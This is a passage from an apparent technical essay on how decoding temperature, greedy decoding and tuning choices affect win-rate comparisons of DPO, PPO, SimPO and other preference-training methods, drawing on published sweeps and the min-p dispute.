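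Other papers use one moderate temperature for every model, often 0.7. *3DCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write code that builds 3D objects, uses 0.7 for its main results and tests that choice by running three Gemini 3 models at five temperatures. For the two stronger models, Pro and Flash, scores at 0, 0.7 and 1.0 were indistinguishable. The smaller Flash Lite did best at 0.7, so the shared setting favored it. At temperature 0, its reasoning grew to about 63,000 tokens per task in one part of the benchmark. These scores aren't win rates, but few papers that report a win rate at a shared 0.7 check the setting this carefully.

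The third version is temperature 1 without truncation, the setting used in the objective behind PPO and DPO. If the reward in that objective is the probability that the judge prefers the response, the expected reward is the win rate at temperature 1. By the same logic, a lab that sampled at 0.7 during PPO should evaluate at 0.7.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They argue that a language model is a distribution over responses, and that a single deterministic response per prompt hides much of what the model does. In their experiments, rare but dangerous responses appeared only under repeated sampling. However, their argument would support any temperature at which responses can vary, not just temperature 1.

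If models should be evaluated at the temperature they were trained at, then PPO's sharp drop in win rate at temperature 1 is the main result of the first DPO experiments, because the model did badly on the distribution it had trained on. But the evaluation does not exactly match the training, since the KL penalty keeps some poor responses in the model's distribution, and these also lower its win rate at temperature 1.

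### One path through the distribution

Greedy decoding produces a single response and ignores how likely the model was to give it. Suppose that, for one prompt, models A and B each have a top response that beats the reference, and all their other responses lose. Model A gives its top response a probability of 0.4, and model B gives its own 0.9.

| Decoding | Model A's win rate | Model B's win rate |
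|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 100% |
| T = 0.5 | 73% | 99% |
| T = 1 | 40% | 90% |

The middle row assumes that a single token determines which response the model writes, that A splits its remaining 0.6 probability equally among six losing responses, and that B has only one losing response.

If A is the SFT model and B the tuned model, training has moved half of the total probability from losing responses to a winning one, yet the greedy win rate does not rise. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the effect of training. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and training raises the probability of the better one from 0.49 to 0.51. The greedy win rate on that prompt jumps from 0% to 100%, while the win rate at temperature 1 rises by two points. Over hundreds of prompts such jumps partly cancel out, but the greedy gap can still be much larger or smaller than the change in the model's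 probabilities. Haldar and colleagues are right that the difference comes from training, but its size is a poor guide to how much training improved the model unless users will also decode greedily. For those users, A and B are equally good on the prompt in the first example.

Song and colleagues found a real case that resembles model A, in which greedy decoding gave a model full credit for a problem it usually got wrong when sampled. In the problem, a boy pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the cost is more than $10 per class attended. He has to attend six, so he can miss four. Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered four under greedy decoding, but 89% of 128 sampled answers were wrong. Even the greedy answer was right only by luck, because the model divided $60 by ten classes to get $6 per class, then subtracted the 6 from 10.

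Greedy decoding does not always produce the model's most likely response. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. Two continuations are equally likely after X, so each full response has probability 0.3. Only one continuation is possible after Y, so that full response has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding chooses X because it is the more likely first token, and so misses the most likely response.

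### Repetition loops

Greedy decoding can also get stuck repeating a phrase. Models learn from ordinary text that a phrase repeated several times in a row is likely to appear again, so each repetition tends to make the next one more probable. Once the repeated phrase is the top choice at every step, greedy decoding continues it until the token limit. Sampling can leave the loop by picking a different token. If a sampled response has a 10% chance of leaving at each repetition, about 12% of such responses will still be looping after 20 repetitions, although real loops become harder to leave as they go on.

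Some models are much more prone than others to repetition under greedy decoding. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) scores the same maths models with greedy decoding and with four samples per problem at temperature 0.6. For Qwen2.5-Math, the two averages were always within 1.7 points of each other. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, they differed by 12 to 18 points because greedy decoding drove the model into endless repetition. Although greedy decoding is supposed to remove noise, the spread between training runs with different random seeds also grew, from at most 1.0 point under sampling to between 2.7 and 9.6 points under greedy decoding.

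Haldar and colleagues' examples also contain loops. Asked whether a queue is an abstract data type or a data structure, the original Qwen2.5-1.5B repeated the letter c until it reached the token limit. A version trained with PL-DPO, which extends DPO to ranked lists, printed "1.1.1.1" and kept repeating the pattern. A version trained with one of the new objectives gave a sensible explanation, then repeated the question until it reached the limit.

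Haldar and colleagues report win rates only for greedy decoding, which makes them harder to interpret. The tuned models won between 49% and 95% of comparisons against the original models, but some of those wins may have come from prompts where the original model got stuck in a loop. Sampling might have prevented some of these loops and narrowed the gap. Learning to avoid loops is a real improvement for anyone who decodes greedily, but we can't tell how much of the improvement would remain at a higher temperature.

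### Temperature 0 on real servers

Greedy decoding often gives different responses to the same prompt, although in principle it should give the same one every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports a test in which a large Qwen3 model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

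The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the programs on its graphics processors (GPUs) may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can slightly alter the scores a model gives to its tokens. The highest-scoring token usually stays the same, but when two tokens are nearly tied, the change can swap them, and the rest of the response may then be completely different.

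Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much the benchmark scores of four models varied under greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME'24 maths contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 set-ups. The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points, and those of the two models without long reasoning were 0.83 and 0.94.

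Even these smaller figures weaken the case for greedy decoding. When Song and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, the standard deviation between runs was 0.57 to 1.82 points. Greedy decoding on different machines may be nearly as noisy as sampling on one, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times and reporting the mean with error bars when resources allow. For a single greedy run, they advise FP32, a 32-bit format. With FP32, one model's responses diverged on 2.2% of maths problems, down from over 90%, but the format doubles memory use and running time.

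Engineers can also remove the cause of the problem. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU programs to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman responses were then identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten programs took 42 seconds to process a set of requests that normally took 26. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical output even on different types of GPU. Researchers who run a fixed set of prompts in fixed batches on their own machine can generally repeat their results without these changes. The problem mostly affects people who use a commercial service or try to reproduce a result on other hardware.

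The judge's verdicts can vary at temperature 0 too, though the effect on a win rate seems small. In *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo judged the same model on Arena-Hard three times, giving win rates of 23.05%, 22.93% and 22.75%. The choice of prompts matters more. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* gives a standard error of up to 1.9 points for a win rate on 805 prompts, which perfectly repeatable responses would not remove.

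### Equal numbers and unequal randomness

The main objection to a shared temperature is that it doesn't make every model equally random, because training can change how far apart the token scores are. Suppose preference training doubled every score and did nothing else. The tuned model at temperature 1 would then behave exactly like the SFT model at 0.5. An evaluator who ran both at 1 might credit training with a gain that lowering the SFT model's temperature would also have produced. Real training changes entropy less uniformly, but the same problem arises.

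Greedy decoding avoids this objection because doubling the scores doesn't change which one is highest. But it ignores how probable each token is, so it can't distinguish model A from model B. Supporters of temperature 1 reply instead that if training made the distribution narrower, that is an effect of training and should count. Neither argument supports a shared temperature of 0.7, though it may still be a reasonable choice for practical reasons, such as avoiding loops or matching how people will use the models.

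Supporters of a shared setting also reply that allowing any adjustment for individual models lets researchers tune for a better score. Suppose temperature made no difference, and a researcher tried five temperatures for a new method but only one for the baseline. Song and colleagues' sampled runs on AlpacaEval typically had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. With that much noise, the best of the five runs would overstate the new method's score by about one point on average. The researcher would gain more if temperature did matter.

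This is a good argument for limiting the researcher's choices, but a shared setting alone does not limit them. Anyone who had seen Rafailov and colleagues' sweep could have picked the shared temperature that made DPO look best, and Bai and colleagues chose shared settings that suited their preference-trained models. Fixing the setting before seeing the results protects against this, and Arena-Hard's default does this well because it predates the models under test.

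Settings that someone else fixed in advance can still differ between models. To avoid "ad-hoc decoding choices", *AIDABench* (2026), a data-analysis benchmark, uses the temperature that each model's provider recommends, such as 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. Experimental models from DPO papers rarely come with an independent recommendation, so the people who trained them usually choose the setting.

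## The case for each model's own setting

People who run a language model can change its temperature. They lower it if the model rambles at 1.0 and raise it if the model gets stuck in loops at 0. They have little reason to keep a setting that makes the model worse, so a win rate measured at such a setting reflects a configuration that hardly anyone uses. An evaluator who accepts this argument will run each model at a setting that suits it. A shared setting that suits one model better puts the other at a disadvantage.

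The size of the handicap is easy to write down. Let W*(π) be a model's win rate at its best setting, and let L(π, d) = W*(π) − W(π, d) be what the model loses by running at setting d instead. For two models that share the setting d,

W(π₁, d) − W(π₂, d) = [W*(π₁) − W*(π₂)] − [L(π₁, d) − L(π₂, d)]

Someone choosing between the models needs the first bracket. The second is zero only if the shared setting lowers both models' scores by the same amount. In Song and colleagues' Arena-Hard runs, switching from greedy decoding to temperature 1 lowered Qwen2-7B's score by 2.5 points more than Llama-3-8B's. Qwen was slightly ahead under greedy decoding, which was the better setting for both models, but Llama was ahead at temperature 1.

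Researchers already apply this reasoning to training. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared nine preference-training methods and tuned the learning rate separately for each, because the best value differed between methods and the choice had a large effect on benchmark scores. Few people would say it was fairer to use one learning rate for all nine. Temperature seems similar, since its effect also differs between models.

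A model's own setting is hard to define. An evaluator can take the developer's recommendation, apply a rule for the type of model or task, or search for the best value. These methods give different values and leave the evaluator very different amounts of freedom.

### The developer's recommendation

Many open-weight models come with a generation_config.json file that holds the developer's default temperature and truncation values. Companies that sell access to a model usually list recommended settings in their documentation. An evaluator who uses these settings has little room to favor one model, and sees roughly the same output as a user who keeps the defaults.

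*AIDABench* follows this policy and rules out tuning for individual tasks. It copies whole presets where the provider gives them. The ordinary version of Qwen3-Max runs at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.8, and the thinking version, which reasons at length before answering, runs at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Both sample only from the 20 most likely tokens. Since temperature and truncation interact, copying the temperature alone would produce a setting that the developer never recommended.

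However, two papers can both follow a provider's recommended settings and still run the same model at different temperatures. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 439 maths problems written from scratch by mathematicians, also follows the providers' advice. Its temperatures match those in *AIDABench* for Gemini 3 Pro and the thinking versions of Qwen3, but it gives the recommended temperature for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 0.6, while *AIDABench* gives 0. Son and colleagues ran Claude with extended thinking, which may account for the difference. Both papers print their values in a table, without which a reader would assume from the words "recommended settings" that the model had run the same way in each.

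Neither benchmark reports win rates against a reference response, but the policy would work easily for one that did. It suits DPO experiments less well. A model that a research group trained last week has no provider, and its inherited configuration file contains settings recommended for its parent. Those settings may no longer suit the model if preference training has changed how it distributes probability.

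### A rule for the type of model or task

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 and all others at 0. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, adopted this rule for 19 open models. They argue that long chains of reasoning need some exploration, while ordinary instruction models benefit from being as deterministic as possible. They kept each model's default truncation values but applied a frequency penalty of 0.05 to all of them, having found that it prevented occasional repetitive loops in long responses. The penalty slightly lowers the scores of tokens already used.

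Some evidence supports a rule against running reasoning models at temperature 0, since greedy decoding drove DeepSeek-R1-Distill into endless repetition. The rule avoids the worst of this repetition without a search over decoding settings.

But this rule works poorly for measuring the effect of reasoning training. If a researcher trains an instruction model to reason and compares the two versions, the rule changes the temperature from 0 to 0.6 along with the weights, so the comparison mixes two effects that a shared setting would have kept separate. Prucs and colleagues write that their common protocol lets them attribute differences to "intrinsic model capability rather than variance in prompt engineering". That is fair for the prompts, but the temperature still depends on how the model is labeled.

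MT-Bench's official configuration assigns different temperatures to different categories of question. This makes sense for a benchmark that includes both maths and creative writing, because a maths problem usually has one right answer and a story can be good in many ways. Within a category, though, every model gets the same temperature, so MT-Bench still compares models at a shared setting, even if one of them would do better at another.

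### Where SimPO's temperatures came from

The *SimPO* paper deserves a closer look, because later papers on DPO variants copied its settings. SimPO is a preference-training method that removes the reference model π_ref from DPO's reward and uses the average log-probability per token instead,

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens, and its loss asks the chosen response to beat the rejected one by a margin γ. The motive has to do with decoding. A model writes from its own probabilities, with no reference model in sight, so Meng and colleagues wanted the training reward to depend on those probabilities too. They found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

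They trained four starting models and generated the AlpacaEval 2 responses at these temperatures:

| Starting model | Temperature | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, after SFT | 0.7 | the settings of Zephyr-7B-beta |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | the settings of Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO |
| Llama-3-8B, after SFT | 0.9 | a search with DPO |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.9 | same value as the row above |

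According to a footnote, the researchers tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on the Llama-3 base model trained with DPO, then used the best one for all methods. They used the default greedy decoding throughout on Arena-Hard and the official temperatures for each category on MT-Bench.

The table combines shared and separate settings. Every method in a row uses the same temperature, but the temperature changes between rows. DPO and SimPO are therefore compared at the same temperature on Mistral-7B, but a reader who compares Mistral with Llama by looking down a column may not notice that each family has its own.

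If the choice of 0.9 favored any method, it was probably DPO. The researchers picked the value that worked best for DPO and used it for the other methods, including their own. The Mistral values also come from models trained with DPO. This is a sound choice when trying to show that a new method is better, because any bias should shrink that method's lead.

SimPO might gain more than DPO from a low temperature, because SimPO trains the model so that likely responses are good ones, whereas DPO only trains the ratio to the reference model. If so, a temperature of 0.9 would have put SimPO at a disadvantage. Without a temperature search for SimPO itself, this remains a guess.

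If the SFT model's probabilities are more spread out than the DPO model's, a temperature of 0.9 makes it sample more bad tokens, and the gain from preference training looks larger than it would with each model at its best setting. On the Llama-3 base model, the SFT version won only 4.6% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons. Some of that deficit could be due to a temperature that wasn't tuned for it, but the same model scored only 3.3% on Arena-Hard under greedy decoding, so it was clearly weak anyway.

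DPO's best temperature may have been higher than 0.9, since 0.9 was the highest value in the grid. Meng and colleagues also don't say which prompts they used to score the search. If they used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, picking the temperature that scored best on them would have slightly inflated DPO's reported score through luck, but not the other methods' scores.

The greedy runs on Arena-Hard suggest that none of this threatens the main result. On Mistral-7B after SFT, SimPO led DPO by 6.4 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (21.5% to 15.1%) and by 6.2 points on Arena-Hard (16.6% to 10.4%). On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the leads were 5.3 and 4.7 points. Since SimPO led under both sampling and greedy decoding, on different sets of prompts, its lead is unlikely to be due to the temperature.

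Rankings are less reliable when methods perform similarly. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, SimPO beat another method, CPO, by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to it by 1.6 on Arena-Hard. The temperature, prompts and reference responses all differed between the two benchmarks, so nobody can tell from these figures which difference reversed the ranking.

### The values spread

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed training with DPO only on the easier preference pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, they ran Mistral models at temperature 0.7 and Llama-3 models at 0.9, as the *SimPO* paper did. They ran Gemma-2 at 0.5 and Qwen-2.5 at 0.7. They call these values "standard practices in the community". At least for Llama-3, the practice comes from a search over five values with one training method.

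Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did much the same in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. Their method, HyPO, modifies DPO by treating the reference model as neutral when it prefers the rejected response. They kept temperatures of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 for the four original starting models, extended 0.5 to a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, and used greedy decoding on Arena-Hard. They applied the same temperatures to HyPO and several other methods that were not in the original search.

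Copying an earlier paper's temperature makes sense when borrowing its scores, which are only comparable if the new model runs at the same temperature. Gao and colleagues, for example, took the scores of several baselines, including DPO, from the *SimPO* paper. A common convention also stops researchers from choosing whatever setting favors their own method.

But a common temperature goes only a small part of the way. Yuan, Yu and colleagues reproduced the baselines, in some cases from the checkpoints that the SimPO team had released, and generated responses with a newer version of the software. Here are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-7B after SFT, at 0.7 in both papers:

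| Method | *SimPO* paper, 2024 | HyPO paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 13.1% | 12.9% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 13.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 22.6% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 27.3% |

The score of KTO, another relative of DPO, stayed the same, while DPO's rose by 7.5 points. DPO's lead over KTO therefore grew from 2 points in the older column to nearly 10 in the newer one. On Arena-Hard, DPO fell from 10.4% to 7.9% and SimPO from 16.6% to 11.2%. Something other than temperature changed these scores, most likely the training runs. A new method that beats a borrowed DPO score by 5 points may not beat a retrained DPO model.

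Copying a value also weakens its original justification. A value found by a search with DPO on Llama-3 was close to that model's own setting. For HyPO on Llama-3-Instruct two years later, the same value is only a shared setting inherited from earlier work. Using it may be perfectly good practice, but it has to be justified as a shared setting, on the grounds that everybody uses it and nobody chose it after seeing the results.

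### What a search on the test prompts adds

Supporters of a shared setting object that the best of several noisy scores overstates the model's quality. The amount of overstatement depends on the size of the errors and the number of settings tried.

Suppose a model does equally well at five temperatures, and each measured win rate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. That is about right for a plain count of wins on 805 prompts when the model wins 20% of the time, since √(0.2 × 0.8 / 805) is 0.014. The largest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the five temperatures will therefore look 1.16 × 1.4 ≈ 1.6 points better than it is. The figure grows slowly with the number of settings:

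| Settings tried | Average inflation, in standard deviations | With an error of 1.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.6 |

Twenty settings is not many. Five temperatures combined with four values of top-p would do it.

The real inflation is smaller for two reasons. First, the runs at different temperatures usually answer the same prompts, so they share some of their error. Prompts that happen to suit the model, for example, raise its score at every temperature. Only the error that differs between runs can affect which setting scores highest. If half of the error variance is shared, the inflation for five settings falls from 1.6 points to about 1.2. Second, the calculation assumes that the settings are equally good. If one of them is truly 5 points better than the others, the search will almost always pick it, and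 the measured score will be close to the true one.

The objection is therefore strongest where temperature matters least. A 1.5-point improvement found by a search may be due entirely to chance, whereas most of a 10-point improvement is real.

An experiment in the HyPO paper shows this at about the right scale, though with a training parameter instead of a temperature. Yuan, Yu and colleagues tested DPO with an extra SFT loss on the chosen responses as a simple alternative to HyPO. They tried five weights for the extra loss and kept the one that did best on AlpacaEval 2 itself. Its length-controlled win rate was 26.1%, compared with 24.3% for plain DPO. That gain of 1.8 points is not much more than the best of five equally useless weights could produce by luck, and the raw win rate was 21.9% for both. Any such luck would have raised the alternative's score and not HyPO's, which was 28.8%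 in the same comparison.

Tuning on the test is sometimes more harmful. Gao and colleagues note that one can use an evaluator such as AlpacaEval 2 to choose what share of training pairs to keep. They chose half for their main dataset after experiments in which a reward model scored responses to AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts. They report win rates 9 to 16% above DPO's, a gap too large for this kind of selection to explain on its own, but selection could explain a smaller lead.

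In a comparison, it is most important that the evaluator search for good settings for both methods. If the evaluator tries five temperatures for each, on the same prompts and with similar errors, the search inflates both scores by about the same amount, and the gap between them is right on average. If only the new method gets five tries, the gap is inflated by the full amount. Readers have reason to suspect this when a paper carefully describes its own method's settings but doesn't explain how it chose the baseline's.

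### The dispute over min-p

The dispute over min-p sampling shows how this can go wrong. Minh Nguyen and colleagues introduced the method in a 2024 paper to keep text coherent at high temperatures. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction p of the most likely token's. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.6 and p is 0.2, the cut-off is 0.12, so min-p drops a token at 0.1. When probability is spread over many tokens and the most likely one has only 0.1, the cut-off falls to 0.02 and many more tokens stay in. The paper presented min-p as better than top-p and other common methods in both quality and diversity, and ICLR 2025, a leading conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation.

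*Turning Down the Heat* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence for min-p, including win rates on creative-writing prompts from AlpacaEval that compared each decoding method with plain sampling at temperature 1. From code released later, they calculated that min-p had been tuned about twice as much as top-p and about ten times as much as plain sampling.

The original paper also reported the higher of min-p's two scores in the relevant comparison but the lower of top-p's. Min-p scored 52.01% with p at 0.05 and 50.14% with p at 0.01, while top-p scored 50.43% with p at 0.98 and 50.07% with p at 0.9. Min-p's reported lead is 1.9 points, but it falls to 1.6 if each method's best score is used and to 0.8 if each method's scores are averaged. The paper gave no margin of error. If its win rates rested on all 805 AlpacaEval prompts, each would have a standard error of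 around 1.8 points, and none of these leads would be strong evidence that min-p is better.

The unequal search could account for min-p's reported lead of 2.0 points over plain sampling at temperature 1. With an error of 1.4 points, the best of ten equally good settings beats a single setting by 2.2 points on average, and the best of thirty beats the best of three by 1.7.

To compare the methods after equal tuning, Schaeffer and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that the original paper had also used. They ran Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with four decoding methods at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six truncation values for each method that had one, and averaged the results over three random seeds. For each method, they then drew N settings at random, took the best score, and averaged it over 150 such draws, with N running from 1 to 100. This gives a curve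 of each method's average best score against the number of settings tried. Plain sampling has no truncation value to vary, so its curve is shorter.

For most models the curves were nearly indistinguishable. Min-p's inventors objected that the prompt format was meant only for Llama models. In a second sweep with the standard format, min-p came out ahead on 2 of 12 models. The best scores in these curves are still partly luck, because the sweep selected settings and scored them on the same problems, but at a given N each method had the same number of chances to get lucky. A maths test with one right answer per problem also makes it hard for a method to show the creative benefits its inventors intended, so this experiment alone could not settle the argument.

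The human ratings are more relevant. In half of the original study's conditions, top-p used p = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, and scored badly. Pooling all conditions into one statistical test then made min-p look better than top-p overall. Schaeffer and colleagues left out that half and ran 12 separate tests on the other. Five favored min-p before correction for the number of tests, and one did after. The min-p researchers then ran a new study that, among other changes, set p for top-p to 0.9 or 0.95. Min-p still won in some conditions, at temperatures of 2 and 3, but its quality and diversity ratings there were lower than at milder settings.

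That last result is a good argument for comparing methods at their best. Min-p can be better than top-p at a shared temperature of 2, but someone who wants good text would not choose that temperature for either method, and the advantage disappears at the temperatures they would choose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that all the methods perform about equally after equal tuning, though they say that more research is needed to establish this.

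### Separate prompts and equal budgets

Defenders of individual settings answer the inflation problem with a standard machine learning method. They divide the prompts into two parts, run every candidate setting on the first, and choose the best one for each model. They then run only the chosen settings on the second part. Errors on the second part did not influence the choice, so the final win rate is right on average for the chosen settings, however many were tried.

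Every method should also get the same number of tries. Choosing settings on separate prompts removes the luck from the reported score, but a longer search still finds better settings, so a method that got fifty tries may beat one that got five just because it was searched longer. Tries are harder to count fairly when methods have different numbers of parameters to tune. Meng and colleagues took care to tune every baseline, but the ranges they list allow 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and three values of β for DPO, each with four learning rates. If they had tried every combination and chosen on the test prompts, with an error of about one point in each score, 48 tries instead of 12 would have given SimPO an advantage of roughly 0.6 points. SimPO's lead on the Mistral models was at least eight times that, so the imbalance hardly matters there. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided the problem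 by drawing the same number of random settings for each method.

Held-out tuning is routine for training parameters but takes more work for temperature. Yuan, Yu and colleagues chose their learning rates and values of β by the lowest loss on a held-out part of the preference data. Computing this loss requires no new text because it uses the model's probabilities for stored responses. The loss doesn't depend on the temperature at which the model will later run, so choosing a temperature requires generating responses and having a judge compare them.

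For a study the size of the *SimPO* paper, with an SFT model and nine training methods, a search over five temperatures on 200 prompts would take 10,000 judgments for each starting model. The final test on AlpacaEval 2 takes 8,050 judgments. A reward model can judge the search outputs cheaply, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, as long as it ranks the temperatures in the same order as the final judge would.

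Two hundred prompts is also a small sample, giving a 20% win rate a standard error of 2.8 points. If one of five temperatures is truly 3 points better than the other four, and the errors are independent, the search will pick it only about half the time. Using the same prompts at every temperature improves the odds of picking the best one. The prompts also need to resemble the test prompts, since a temperature that suits short factual questions may not suit long creative ones.

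## The case for reporting the whole temperature curve

Whether evaluators use one shared setting or give each model its own, they get a single win rate per model that depends on the temperature chosen. Some evaluators argue that no temperature is neutral, because 0, 0.7 and 1 each suit some models better than others. They think a comparison should instead report each model's win rate as a curve across a range of temperatures.

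Such a curve contains both of the other comparisons. Reading two models' curves at the same temperature gives the shared-setting result, and comparing their highest points gives the best-against-best result, although the highest point of a noisy curve is partly luck. How much more the curve adds depends on a factual question. Write the gap between two models at temperature T as

G(T) = W(π₁, T) − W(π₂, T)

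If G is about the same at every temperature, testing at one is enough. If G changes in size but keeps its sign, testing at one temperature identifies the better model but may badly misstate the margin. If G changes sign, which model is better depends on the temperature. In the first DPO sweep, DPO led PPO by four points at temperature 0 and by much more at temperature 1.

### Standard DPO at 25%

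Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, ran a sweep on the same summarisation task, TL;DR, to test a method that adjusts DPO's β during training. For each batch of preference pairs they compute M, the difference between the rewards that DPO implicitly gives the chosen and rejected responses, and set

β_batch = [1 + α(mean M − M₀)] · β₀

where M₀ is a running average of M, β₀ is the starting value and α controls the strength of the adjustment. A batch with unusually large differences gets a higher β, so the model changes less in response to it. The method also drops a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs whose difference is far from average, because such pairs are often mislabelled or teach the model little.

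The sweep ran from temperature 0 to 1, with GPT-4 as the judge and the chosen summaries as reference responses. At temperature 1, standard DPO won 25% of its comparisons and β-DPO won 54%. Two other versions used either the adjustment or the filtering alone. Of the four, only β-DPO stayed above 50% across the range. In a second sweep on the HH dialogues, β-DPO was ahead at every temperature.

The 25% figure is hard to reconcile with the robustness that Rafailov and colleagues reported for DPO, but differences between the experiments might explain the discrepancy. Wu and colleagues used the chosen summaries as references instead of the Reddit posters' own. Because the references were the same at every temperature, this should mostly raise or lower the whole curve without making it steeper. They also had GPT-4 judge with the simple prompt, which had favoured long and repetitive summaries in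 2023.

The third difference, β, seems the most likely cause. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 on TL;DR, while Wu and colleagues give 0.1 as their default, which lets the model move much further from the SFT model. DPO's loss only involves responses in the preference data, so a model that has moved a long way may give substantial probability to responses that no annotator compared. Greedy decoding would rarely produce these responses, but sampling at temperature 1 would. Neither paper reports a temperature sweep at both values of β, so this is a guess. If it is right, DPO is robust to high temperatures only when β is large enough.

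β-DPO's lead over standard DPO also varies a lot between experiments. On AlpacaEval 2, with the settings from the *SimPO* paper, it led by 2.9 points in length-controlled win rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by 2.6 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. On TL;DR at temperature 1, it led by 29 points. The tasks and models also differ, so temperature can't explain the whole difference, but a reader who saw only the TL;DR result would think the method's advantage was much larger than one who saw only the AlpacaEval 2 results.

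### PPO and falling temperatures

The 2023 PPO model did best at temperature 0 and worst at 1. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* reports that on TL;DR, PPO instead gets worse as the temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.75 and 0.25, while DPO gets better. The researchers think PPO gets worse because it was trained on samples drawn at temperature 1.0, so a lower temperature moves it away from the distribution it learned on. That explanation doesn't hold for the 2023 PPO model if it was also trained on samples drawn at 1.0.

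The two PPO models had little in common. The 2023 model had six billion parameters, while the 2025 model had one billion and came from Pythia, with a ready-made SFT model and reward model from the CleanRL project. The researchers tried three strengths of KL penalty and kept the weakest, and they trained PPO with 32-bit numbers because it could collapse at lower precision. They also capped summaries at 128 tokens and instructed the judge, GPT-4o mini, to prefer the shorter summary as long as it was clear and kept the main idea.

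Those instructions may matter. Both of the PPO model's summaries printed in the paper copy whole sentences from the post. If copying is the model's most likely behavior, a lower temperature would make it copy more, and a judge looking for short summaries would mark it down. Two examples are weak evidence, particularly since the researchers chose them to show PPO losing, but this explanation is consistent with the 2023 result.

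The studies also measured win rates differently. Rafailov and colleagues compared every summary with a fixed reference, so a fall in PPO's curve could only come from a change in PPO's summaries. The 2025 win rates compare methods head-to-head at the same temperature, so PPO's can fall because its rivals improve. For example, if PPO and DPO are level at temperature 1, and cooling doubles DPO's odds of winning while PPO's summaries stay as good as before, PPO's win rate falls from 50% to 33%. The sweep therefore shows that PPO gained less from cooling than its rivals did, though PPO may not have got worse. This still contradicts the 2023 result, in which PPO gained far more from cooling than DPO.

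The paper's own method, DRPO, still came first. It uses a training signal designed to stay accurate if either the preference model or the reference model is wrong. On TL;DR, it beat both PPO and DPO at all three temperatures. On the HH dialogues, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the whole order stayed much the same. One version of DRPO came first, the other was about level with DPO, and PPO came last.

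The paper also compares DRPO with seven variants of DPO on TL;DR at temperature 1.0. DRPO won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons, depending on the variant. IPO lost 98.5% of the time, so it was probably producing broken text. Since DPO improved at lower temperatures, some of its variants may also improve. If so, these win rates overstate DRPO's lead at temperature 0.25.

### A crossing within the noise

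*TUR-DPO* has the clearest example of two training methods changing places. Its method, also called TUR-DPO, breaks each response into a graph of claims and the links that support them, rewards well-supported reasoning, and gives less weight to preference pairs it is unsure about. The experiments used models of seven to eight billion parameters, 2,000 HH prompts for evaluation and three training seeds per setting. These are the win rates:

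| Temperature | DPO | PPO | TUR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 64.9% | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | 65.5% | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| 0.7 | 63.8% | 66.9% | 66.8% |
| 0.9 | 61.2% | 64.0% | 65.1% |

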